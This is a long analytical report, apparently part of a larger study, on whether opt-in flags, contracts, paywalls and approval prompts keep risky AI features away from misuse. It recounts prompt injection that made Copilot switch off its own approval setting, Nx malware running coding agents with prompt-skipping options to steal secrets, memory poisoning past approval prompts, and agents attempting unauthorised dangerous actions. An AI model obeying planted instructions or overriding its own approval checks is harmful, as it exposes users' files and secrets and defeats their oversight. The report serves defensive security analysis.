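AI companies also set rules for approved users and try to catch those who break them. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, a contract for organisations, limits access to legitimate, defensive and authorised security work by the customer's own staff. A customer breaches the contract if it gave false information in its application or fails to report a change. The customer is responsible for all activity through its approved accounts and keys, and must report suspected misuse immediately.

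OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. It can also demand more documents or impose new conditions. These powers let it act on a suspicion without first proving a crime, which is useful if an attack is under way, but they leave honest customers with little protection against a mistaken suspension.

If misuse of a customer's approved credentials harms someone outside the contract, the customer must cover OpenAI's resulting damages and legal costs. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply, but there is an exception for government bodies that cannot legally accept this term.

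This gives an employer a strong reason to supervise its staff. If an employee of an incident-response firm used its approved account to attack someone, the firm could face a large bill even if its managers knew nothing about it. But the same term may discourage honesty, because the firm has to tell OpenAI about the misuse at once and its report could become evidence against it. The threat of a bill also does little to deter a criminal who expects not to be identified, or a front company with no assets.

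Helton compares these programmes to banking, where US law can hold a bank responsible for what its customers do with their money. He suspects that AI companies may be checking users partly to protect themselves from lawsuits over their customers' attacks, and expects the first such lawsuit to show whether the checks give them any protection.

Banks also learn what each customer normally does so that they can notice unusual activity. An AI company could compare an approved user's requests with the work described in their application for access. This should help if someone approved to check reported flaws starts scanning hundreds of unrelated companies. It would be less useful against professionals whose crimes resemble their jobs, like the three men in the ransomware case.

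Keeping logs of this kind puts honest users at risk. Wybitul warns that linking people's real identities to their requests could lead to surveillance and leaks.

Monitoring also has to work quickly. Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases in which the model refused only after leaving working attack code, or a working demonstration of a flaw, in the user's workspace. Eight involved Opus 4.8, which processed about 247,000 tokens (pieces of text) on average before refusing. With the newer GPT-6 Astra, 863 of 865 refusals came immediately. An approved user faces fewer of these automatic blocks, so the company may depend more on a later review. By then the user may already have what they need for an attack, and removing their access would only prevent later ones.

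OpenAI acknowledges that its measures can't prevent all misuse. Its contract sets out what the company may do about a bad customer, but not how often it takes action. To judge whether monitoring works, outsiders would need to know how many approvals a company has revoked for misuse, how many users it was monitoring and how long each case took to detect. Helton mentions no warning or loss of access after Claude wrote the ransomware, but he published his account soon afterwards, so a slower review might still have caught him.

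## Do developer modes and opt-in flags keep risky features with skilled users?

Developer modes and opt-in flags mostly fail to restrict risky features to skilled users, because nobody checks who turns them on. A beginner who ignores the warning gets the same access as an expert. Users of these features risk accidents, such as deleted files, and prompt injection, in which an AI agent follows instructions that someone has hidden in a web page or file.

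### What do the switches turn off?

ChatGPT's developer mode lets users connect outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to other software. The tools can change data as well as read it, for example by updating a customer's record. The feature is for developers who understand how to configure and test apps safely, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, but anyone with a Plus or Pro subscription can turn it on in settings.

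Coding agents normally ask for permission before they do something risky. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's Manual mode requires the user to approve most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Bypass mode removes almost all of these prompts.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach and an approval policy that determines when it must ask to go further. By default, Codex can write only in the project's folder and can't use the network. A user can turn off the approval prompts and keep the sandbox, but the full-access option removes both.

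| Switch | What protection remains | Warning | Employer control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT developer mode | Confirmation before changes, by default | "Powerful but dangerous" | Only administrators or owners can enable it in a workspace |
| Claude Code bypass mode | Prompts before a few actions, such as deleting the home folder | Use only in an isolated environment | Administrators can disable it |
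| Codex full access | Neither the sandbox nor the prompts | "Not recommended" | Administrators can set limits that users can't override |

Users can weaken some of the remaining protections too. ChatGPT can remember an approval for the rest of a conversation. It also relies on each tool's own label to tell which actions only read data, so a mislabelled tool could presumably change something without a prompt. Claude Code normally shows its bypass warning only the first time, when it asks the user to accept responsibility.

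Employer control over these settings comes closest to a skill check, because an administrator who knows the staff can decide who may turn them on. OpenAI explains the ChatGPT rule in a help article, *Developer mode and full MCP connectors in ChatGPT beta*, and the Codex limits in *Managed configuration*. Anthropic lets organisations disable both automatic approval and bypass mode. But people who use these tools on personal accounts have no administrator, and they probably include many beginners.

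In meetpateltech's Hacker News thread *ChatGPT Developer Mode*, the user simonw doubted that the warning would have much effect, saying that people pay little attention to warnings and that most of those experimenting with MCP don't fully understand prompt injection.

### How many people turn them on?

Bypass mode in Claude Code is too widely used to be a specialist feature. A quarter of interactive sessions start in it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these people work in an isolated environment, as the warning advises.

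People also approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

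These figures have several limits. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so some newcomers may have wanted more automation but not yet changed the setting. The approval data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so even the most experienced had used the product for only a few months. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automation from the start.

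### Do people read the prompts?

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. It put the rate at 97% in August 2026. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may be reading the plans more closely, but they may also reject a plan because they dislike its design, which has nothing to do with safety.

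Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the reviewer missed.

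The testers weren't working on their own projects or computers, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Someone with years of work on a laptop might read the prompts more carefully. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, which supported its decision to make automatic review the default. Still, the catch rate would have to be much higher than 13.6% for prompts to be a reliable protection.

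Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. A model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode. The figures also don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary sessions, because Anthropic looked only at flagged ones.

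Developers' own accounts suggest that many don't read permission requests closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) surveyed software practitioners about how they handle them. Of the 107 who answered those questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

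### Are experienced users safer or just less cautious?

Experienced users may have a good reason to approve more actions automatically. They can watch the agent and stop it when it goes wrong instead of checking each step, which would fit the rise in interruptions. This works for mistakes that develop slowly, such as a misunderstanding of the task. It works less well for a single command that deletes a database or sends a password to a stranger, because the harm may be complete before anyone reacts.

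Skill helps people get more from an agent. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to rate each user's expertise in the task. Sessions rated novice ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices recovered less often and were more likely to give up.

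But this study measured whether people completed their tasks, not whether they avoided harm. It also defined expertise differently from the kind a security flag requires. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must apply counts as an expert, even with no programming experience. That accountant could get excellent results from an agent without knowing what a shell command will do.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found little sign that knowledge makes people more careful with permissions. Of the 203 developers they surveyed who use coding agents, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% did the same. Code review can miss a dangerous action, because a command that exposes a secret may leave no trace in the finished code.

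Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to be fully explained by heavy use, which might both expose people to more incidents and make them tired of prompts. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more unreviewed approvals than others, for six of the seven types of action.

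The survey relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, so it can't establish why these groups differed. Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. This suggests that what people routinely check matters more than what they know about the dangers, although careful people may simply tend both to inspect changes and to refuse risky requests.

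Opt-in flags have this problem even if everyone who uses them is skilled. Skill may help someone decide when to skip the prompts and how to isolate the agent first, but it doesn't keep them attentive after fifty prompts.

### OpenClaw reaches the public

OpenClaw, an open-source agent previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is a tool for experts that quickly spread to other users when it became popular in January 2026. People run it on their own computers or servers and let it read files, browse the web and run commands. It decides when to use its add-ons, called skills, and how to combine them, so a small mistake in its permissions can have large effects.

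OpenClaw's own creator said it wasn't safe for everyone, according to João Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. The documentation includes security pages, but Fortune (2026) reported that most average users were unlikely to understand the problems fully.

Installing OpenClaw became very easy. The personal blog post *Who is OpenClaw for?* describes a one-line installer that opens a friendly guided setup. The harder work comes afterwards, when the owner has to manage a program that runs constantly, look after its keys and check skills written by strangers. Tencent Cloud, DigitalOcean and Alibaba Cloud then reduced installation to one click, according to Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026), while experts were advising people to run OpenClaw only in isolation and with throwaway credentials.

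The difficulty of setting up a server probably served as a crude skill test. The installers removed that barrier without adding another, and the agent's permissions stayed just as broad.

Security companies soon found many OpenClaw installations that anyone on the internet could reach. Censys, which scans the internet, explains in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the software is meant to run locally or behind a protected connection. An exposed copy therefore usually means that its owner got a basic setting wrong. Silas Cutler of Censys gave the first count in the table to eSecurity Planet for *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. SecurityScorecard's two figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and a later news report, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.

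| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Silas Cutler, Censys | More than 21,000 |
| 27 January to 8 February | João Cruz, Bitsight | More than 30,000 |
| By February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214, later more than 135,000 |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 |

These counts do not show clearly whether the problem was getting better. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) describes the March figure as a sharp fall from February's peak and credits the repeated warnings. But the highest February figure came from a different company, which may have counted differently, and Censys's March figure was three times its January count.

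The counts also don't show how many owners were novices, since experts misconfigure servers too. Exposure doesn't mean that anyone broke in, though SecurityScorecard judged 63% of the installations it observed to be vulnerable and linked 549 to earlier breaches. But scans can't detect a beginner who runs OpenClaw at home with access to every file and password on the machine, so the number of people taking on more risk than they understand could be much higher than any of these figures.

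### Is a visible switch better than a workaround?

Defenders of these flags can reply that people will skip the prompts anyway, so developers should offer an official way to do it. An official switch can have an alarming name and a warning. An employer can find and lock it, and the developer can keep a few last protections, as Claude Code does for commands that would delete the user's home folder. None of this is possible if users invent their own methods.

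There is good evidence that they do. By June 2026, nearly half of active Claude Code command-line users had written rules to approve some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically any command. For example, a rule that always lets the agent run Python in effect lets it do anything a Python program can do. These users may never see the bypass warning, and some may not realise how much they have allowed.

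*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. Another 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the action would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it also approves everything in the script. Even an expert would gain little from reading such a prompt carefully.

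The reply makes a convincing case against endless prompts but is weaker as a defence of the flag, because the workarounds spread even though Claude Code already had an official switch. A flag may also attract people who would never have written their own rules. Nobody has published data on how many bypass users would have made their own workarounds without it.

Both sides of this argument assume that the choice is between constant interruption and no protection. Newer designs avoid that choice.

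### Sandboxes and automatic review

A sandbox lets an agent work freely inside a limited area and ask permission only to act outside it. Anthropic has reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, a figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The operating system enforces the limits, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but someone still has to set the limits correctly. Many tasks also need network access, and a sandboxed agent can still delete the project it is working on.

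In automatic review, a second AI model decides whether to allow risky actions. In Claude Code's version, called auto mode, edits inside the project generally go ahead, and a classifier checks most other actions before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the contents of files and web pages so that they can't influence the decision. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode also suspends very broad rules that users wrote to avoid prompts.

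Codex's Auto-review works on top of its sandbox, so it only checks actions that would otherwise need approval. Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar system. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Cursor's Gomes and McPeak, makes the same case against constant prompts.

An early version of the classifier Anthropic uses to review Claude's actions wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous without authorisation. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, it might take a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

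Later testing was more encouraging. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic used the results to cut the classifier's miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against its own and OpenAI's agents. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with Codex's full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Attacks on the three Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time in bypass mode and never in auto mode, so most of that resistance came from the models rather than the reviewer.

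Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who checks every action, and it still recommends human review for important changes to live systems. Auto mode most benefits people who were skipping the prompts or clicking through them.

Users could also set their own rules in everyday terms, such as whether the agent may spend money or delete things. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people without a professional software background, who supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the users' own rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving approval to an automatic reviewer. Participants mostly told the agent to ask them later, and then approved most of the actions they should have stopped.

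A safer default avoids this problem because beginners don't have to configure anything. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, first for individual and small-team plans and later for the others. People who saved a different setting keep it unless they switch, and bypass mode is still available to anyone whose employer hasn't disabled it.

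## Can people or software be tricked into switching protections off?

Attackers have long tricked people into switching off protections on their own computers, a kind of deceit called social engineering. Since 2025 they have also used software to switch off the protections of AI tools without persuading anyone. Few AI cases are public, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary computer security. That evidence is only an analogy, but spreadsheets and AI agents both have protections that a user can turn off and an attacker wants off.

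### Office macros and the missing button

A macro is a small program stored inside an Office document. Businesses use macros to automate routine work, and criminals have used them to install malware. For years, Office showed a warning bar above any document that contained macros, with a button to enable them. Criminals sent documents that urged the reader to press the button, usually by claiming that the contents were important and couldn't be read otherwise. Microsoft's Kellie Eickmeyer acknowledged that people could enable macros with a click despite the warning, according to the technology site Thurrott.

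In 2022 Microsoft removed the button for enabling macros in files from the internet. Windows attaches a hidden label to most files downloaded or received by email, and Office now blocks macros in labelled files by default. To run a blocked macro, a user has to open the file's properties and tick a box, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. An employer can remove that option too. The security company Sophos explains that administrators could already stop staff from allowing such macros before 2022, but they had to turn that setting on.

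The new default doesn't check anyone's identity or skill. It just replaces one obvious click with several less obvious ones.

Criminals largely gave up on macros. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that macro use in the email attacks the company tracked fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. By mid-2023, macros had almost disappeared from those attacks, according to Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate*. IBM, which measured spam, found a 93% annual fall in emails carrying documents with macros, with almost none after late March 2023.

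Oddly, most of the early fall came before the block reached most users. Microsoft began a preview in April 2022 and says the main rollout began on 27 July, after Proofpoint's period had ended. Criminals may have changed their methods as soon as Microsoft announced its plans. Microsoft had also said in October 2021 that it would block an older kind of Excel macro, which probably explains part of the fall. A single group can also change these numbers, as one did in March 2022 by sending a large wave of infected spreadsheets.

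As attackers' use of macros declined, Proofpoint saw a rise of nearly 175% in campaigns using other kinds of attachment, such as Windows shortcuts and archive files. Some of these attachments also kept the hidden label off the document inside. Neither Proofpoint nor IBM measured how many people got malware on their computers, so the block may have moved some of the harm instead of preventing it.

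Still, the attackers had difficulty switching methods. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals trying one method after another in 2023 without finding a reliable replacement. Only some of the more sophisticated groups had the time and money to develop and test new methods, which other groups copied weeks or months later.

### Scams that get people to paste commands

Blocking attachments doesn't stop scams that get people to enter the harmful command themselves. An early version, self-XSS, targets the developer console, a browser tool for people who build websites. The scammer promises a reward, such as a hidden feature, to anyone who pastes code there, and the code then runs with access to the victim's logged-in account. Chrome and Firefox now make new console users type a phrase before they can paste code, but a scammer can include the phrase in the instructions.

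ClickFix is a newer scam that works on the whole computer. A web page shows a fake error message or a fake test that the visitor is human, then tells the visitor to fix the problem by copying and running a command. SC Media reports that Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* found ClickFix was the most common way attackers first got into victims' systems. The 2026 edition again lists this kind of deception among the heavily used routes but doesn't rank it (Microsoft, 2026).

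The developer console and the command line were made for people who know what they are typing. Being hard to use once kept most beginners out, but it doesn't protect them when a stranger supplies the text. Opt-in flags in coding agents have the same weakness, because many are just a few extra words in a command. A fake installation guide could include those words, and a beginner would have no reason to treat them differently from the rest of the command.

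### Do skilled users pay more attention to warnings?

Browser warnings stop many people. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, studied more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users during ordinary browsing. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's.

A different type of warning was much less effective at stopping users. When Chrome warned that it couldn't confirm a connection to a website was secure, users continued anyway 70.2% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in Firefox. The browsers presented this warning differently, which suggests that design matters, although their users may also have differed.

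Skilled users did not seem more cautious than others. Akhawe and Felt couldn't test anyone's skill, so they used running the Linux operating system or an early test version of the browsers as a sign of it. In many comparisons, though not all, these groups clicked through malware and phishing warnings more than other users did. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technical people may trust their own computers more, be curious about the blocked page, or find the warning patronising.

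The study counted clicks, not infections, and an expert who clicks through a warning may be right that the page is harmless. Still, the result fits Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, in which those who knew about security problems with agents approved more actions without close review.

The better browser warnings had advantages over a coding agent's permission prompts. They appeared rarely, filled the window and interrupted something the user could usually do without. An agent's prompts can appear dozens of times an hour, and each one holds up work the user asked for. Most people in the browser study also didn't have a scammer on the phone telling them what to press.

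### Malware that ran its victims' own AI tools

On 26 August 2025, attackers published infected versions of Nx, a popular set of packages for building software. Kurmi (2025) reports in *s1ngularity* that these versions stayed online for just over five hours and may have exposed thousands of developers.

The malware looked for AI coding tools that the victim had already installed. It started them with the options that skip permission prompts and instructed them to search the computer for valuable files, including cryptocurrency wallets, access keys and other secrets. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools in this way. Microsoft's (2026) guide to its 2026 security report puts the damage at about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims.

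The victims installed or updated a package they had reason to trust, and the malware then turned on the dangerous option without anyone having to persuade them. A developer who had read every warning and always approved each action by hand was as exposed as one who never read the warnings.

The AI tools may not have added much to the theft. Malware that can start a coding agent can usually search files by itself, and Microsoft's totals don't separate what the agents found from what the rest of the malware took. Using an agent mainly saved the attackers from writing a detailed search program. But the agents available in 2026 can do far more than look for files, so the same method could cause more damage now.

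### Text that changed an assistant's settings

The same month, Microsoft fixed a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported. Copilot could edit a project's files without the user's approval, including the file with the setting that controlled whether it needed approval to run commands. An attacker could hide instructions in something Copilot was likely to read, such as a comment in someone else's code. If Copilot followed them, it would turn off the approval prompts and could then run the attacker's commands.

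Unlike the Nx malware, this attack didn't require getting a program onto the computer, because Copilot was already there and had permission to edit the file. Rehberger's research showed that such an attack was possible, but it isn't evidence that criminals used it.

An agent's memory can create a similar weakness. Some agents keep notes between sessions, and an attacker who gets text into those notes can influence what the agent does later. Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to test them, found that a false policy in an agent's memory could get the agent past an approval prompt without any change to the setting itself. The team most often saw planted text arrive by email.

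### Why is a switch that software can flip weaker?

A program normally runs with the permissions of the person who started it, so it can edit that person's settings, add an option to a command and often click buttons on the screen. A label such as "dangerous" may make a person hesitate, but it has no effect on malware.

The number of victims can also grow much faster. Attackers who control a popular package can reach every computer that installs it, whereas a scammer has to persuade people one at a time. Suppose malware reaches N computers, a share p of their owners would agree to switch the protection off, and a share r of those would change their minds if they had to wait. The number of computers left unprotected is

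N × p × (1 − r).

Suppose malware infects 1,000 computers. If software can switch protections off by itself, effectively all 1,000 are left unprotected. If each owner has to confirm with a fingerprint and 5% do, the number falls to 50. If a fifth of those people change their minds during a waiting period, it falls to 40. These figures are invented, but they show that the largest gain may come from requiring a person to confirm at all.

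That requirement is hard to enforce on a computer the attacker already controls. A coding agent is a program on the user's machine, and malware may be able to replace it with a copy that skips the request. The switch is much safer where the user's software can't reach it, such as in an administrator's account or on the AI company's servers.

The filters that block cyber and biology requests run on the companies' servers, so malware on a laptop can't remove them. It can only use the access the owner's account already has. On an approved security researcher's laptop, that could include looser cyber safeguards. The attacker wouldn't need to steal a password or key, since the researcher would already be signed in.

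### How Android makes people wait a day

Google has built the most elaborate public example of a switch for turning off protections that is designed to be hard to pressure people into using. It wants Android developers to verify their identity and register their apps. Phone owners who want to install an app from an unverified developer have to go through what Google calls the advanced flow.

Google designed the flow to counter phone scams. A scammer may claim that the victim's money is at risk or that a relative is in trouble, then stay on the line and explain how to dismiss each security warning. Google cites a 2025 survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance in which 57% of adults had experienced a scam in the past year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Android Dev Verification Amid Openness Debate* reports that, according to Google's own analysis, malware is more than 90 times as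 frequent in apps from outside its store.

Google announced the steps in March 2026 and began releasing them in August. The table combines its reasons with the most obvious limits.

| Step | Purpose | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Find the setting in the developer menu and turn it on | Prevents accidental changes | A scammer can give directions |
| Unlock the phone again | Confirms that the owner is present | The owner is the one being deceived |
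| Confirm that nobody is applying pressure | Prompts the victim to recognise a scam | A scammer can dictate the answer |
| Restart the phone | Ends calls and remote access | A scammer can call back |
| Wait 24 hours, then confirm again | Removes the urgency and leaves time to ask for help | Some scams build trust over weeks |
| Allow unverified apps for seven days or indefinitely | Lets people limit how long the setting stays open | Many may choose the permanent option |

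The restart and the wait protect victims most, because they don't depend on the victim answering honestly or noticing anything wrong. A scammer who has spent an hour creating panic has to let the victim go for a day, during which a friend or a bank might step in.

Google tried to limit the inconvenience to experienced users. They go through the process once and afterwards see only a dismissible warning. Someone who turns the setting off by mistake has ten minutes to restore it without another wait, according to Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android's controversial new sideloading flow* (2026). Developers can skip the process by installing apps from a computer with ADB, a standard Android programming tool. This exemption works as a rough skill test that will suit most programmers, but a patient scammer might teach a victim to use ADB, as ClickFix scammers do with other developer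 tools.

The flow also covers updates to apps people already have. Users objected, but Google's Mishaal Rahman replied that a harmless app could later receive a malicious update.

There is no evidence yet on whether the flow reduces scams. The verification rule took effect on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and only for apps from participating stores. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google will start extending the rule worldwide in January 2027 and apply it to all other app sources over the following months. Until then, the rule doesn't cover an app that a scammer sends directly to a victim, the case the flow was made for.

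Google says that registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installs. Few people are therefore likely to need the flow, but the figure is weak evidence about scams, since malicious apps could make up a large part of the rest. Criminals might also register under a false or stolen identity.

Many enthusiasts dislike Android's new rules for installing unverified apps. In an Android Authority poll of more than 7,300 readers after the March announcement, 79% thought the rules hurt Android's openness or went too far. *Take a look* (Simons, 2026) describes similar frustration among users when the first screenshots of the flow appeared. Readers of an Android news site are more likely than most people to install unverified apps, so they face much of the inconvenience and probably get little of the benefit.

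### Which of these designs do AI products use?

OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted administrator control but not the designs that slow people down. The comparison below covers the three switches from the previous section (ChatGPT's developer mode, Claude Code's bypass mode and Codex's full access) and related protections for accounts and keys.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness | Use in these AI products |
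|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Gives a deceived user time to reconsider | Delays honest users and fails against patient scammers | None of the three switches |
| Forced restart | Cuts off a scammer who is watching or talking | The scammer can reconnect | None of the three switches |
| Confirmation on a second device | Malware on one machine can't finish alone | A deceived user may still confirm | OpenAI requires a security key for individual Daybreak accounts, but not to flip a switch |
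| Administrator-only setting | Takes the decision away from the user and the user's software | Doesn't help people with personal accounts | All three products offer it to organisations |
| Automatic expiry | Limits how long a mistake lasts | Serious harm can take seconds | Anthropic's seven-day limit on some API keys, but not a saved bypass setting |

Administrator control is the best defense against both kinds of trickery. A scammer can't talk an employee into changing a setting that the employee has no power to change, and malware running under the employee's account normally can't change it either. But administrators can fall for scams too, and one administrator's mistake may affect the whole company. Many developers also have administrator rights on their own laptops, which may let malware undo a lock stored there.

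People on personal accounts have no such protection, and Android's steps might help them most. A one-day wait before someone first uses bypass mode would disrupt a fake tutorial, because the beginner would have to come back the next day and still want to follow it. The wait would also annoy the many people who rely on that mode, and some would probably write broad approval rules instead.

Tying the wait to the account would inconvenience developers less than tying it to the computer. Developers often set up new machines and temporary test environments, and waiting a day for each would make the feature useless. With an account-level wait, they would wait one day in total. The AI company would also keep the record of the wait on its own servers, where malware couldn't edit it, but it would still rely on the program on the user's computer to report its mode accurately.

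A waiting period doesn't help people who switched their protections off long ago. Having the switch-off expire automatically would help them more. Google added a version of this in December 2026 to Advanced Protection, a set of stronger security features for Android. Users can now pause the protection for three hours, after which it turns back on (Lee and Farafonova, 2026, *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android*). Organisations can also turn it on for the devices they manage.

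A three-hour pause would be too long for a coding agent. But if bypass mode ended with each task, developers would at least have to choose it again, and it would not always be on already when malware ran or a developer followed a bad tutorial.

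## Does limiting a feature to paying or business customers reduce harm?

A fee can deter people who would misuse a feature only if it were free, but it doesn't test what users know or intend. The most detailed evidence comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Users had been posting large numbers of sexualised images of real people on X, the social network xAI owns, and in January 2026 xAI limited some of Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. The number of images fell, but people could still generate them without paying in several other ways, and limits on content probably did more than the paywall to change what Grok posted.

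### What can a payment or a contract do?

Charging for each account does the most to deter people who would misuse a feature on a whim or open accounts in bulk. It does much less to deter criminals who expect a profit or pay with stolen cards.

Payment also leaves a record. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit research group, argues in *Grok'd* that paying users are much easier to hold accountable. Someone who has to give billing details will find it harder to open several accounts or return after a ban. CIR acknowledges that X accepts cryptocurrency, which can hide the payer, but thinks that even having to pay that way deters casual users.

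The deepfake expert Henry Ajder is less convinced, because people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). A payment record also helps only after someone has made the image.

A contract can make a customer liable if its staff misuse the feature, as OpenAI's cyber contract does. But it doesn't show which employee is using the model or why. AI companies that want to know more have to add other checks, such as the government ID check in OpenAI's Verified Organization scheme.

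### How the images spread on X

Making and sharing a sexualised fake of someone used to require finding a tool, uploading a photo, generating the image in private and then posting it somewhere else.

Grok combined these steps into one, as Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026). A user could reply to someone's photo on X, tag Grok and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result publicly.

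After Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December 2025, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Their newspaper, the New York Times, estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, estimated that Grok made just over three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

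CCDH's estimate is higher partly because it included men and children. It also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and its figure for children is based on 101 images in its sample. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives figures from before and after the paywall, but for "minimal attire", which is a different measure.

| Period | Source | What the researchers examined | Result |
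|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | AI Forensics | 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| 29 December to 8 January | CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 images | About 65% sexualised |
| 1 to 7 January | New York Times | 525,000 images, sorted by two AI models with some manual checks | At least 41% probably sexualised images of women |
| 13 to 14 January | AI Forensics | Images posted by Grok on X | Under 10% showed people in minimal attire |
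| 19 February to 27 March | Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 public conversations in which Grok made an image | About 3% produced a sexualised image at the user's explicit request |

### Which routes stayed free?

X introduced the paywall on 8 January, or 9 January by some accounts. After that, when a non-subscriber tagged Grok and asked for an image, Grok refused and posted a link to subscribe.

The restriction covered only those tagged requests. The Portland Medium's *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation* reports that anyone could still use an "edit image" button on pictures posted to X, and that Grok's separate website and app still made images for free. CIR found that the website didn't require a login, a bank card or an identity check. A CIR staff member used the site to alter a childhood photo of themselves so that it showed them in a bikini.

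Users who didn't pay therefore lost the easiest way to humiliate someone in public, but they could still make an image elsewhere and post it themselves. According to Nolan, the UK prime minister's spokesperson complained that X had merely started charging for a feature that could make illegal images. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whom users had targeted, told Nolan that many of the accounts involved were already verified. Verification comes with a paid subscription, so the paywall wouldn't have stopped those accounts.

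### How much did the paywall do by itself?

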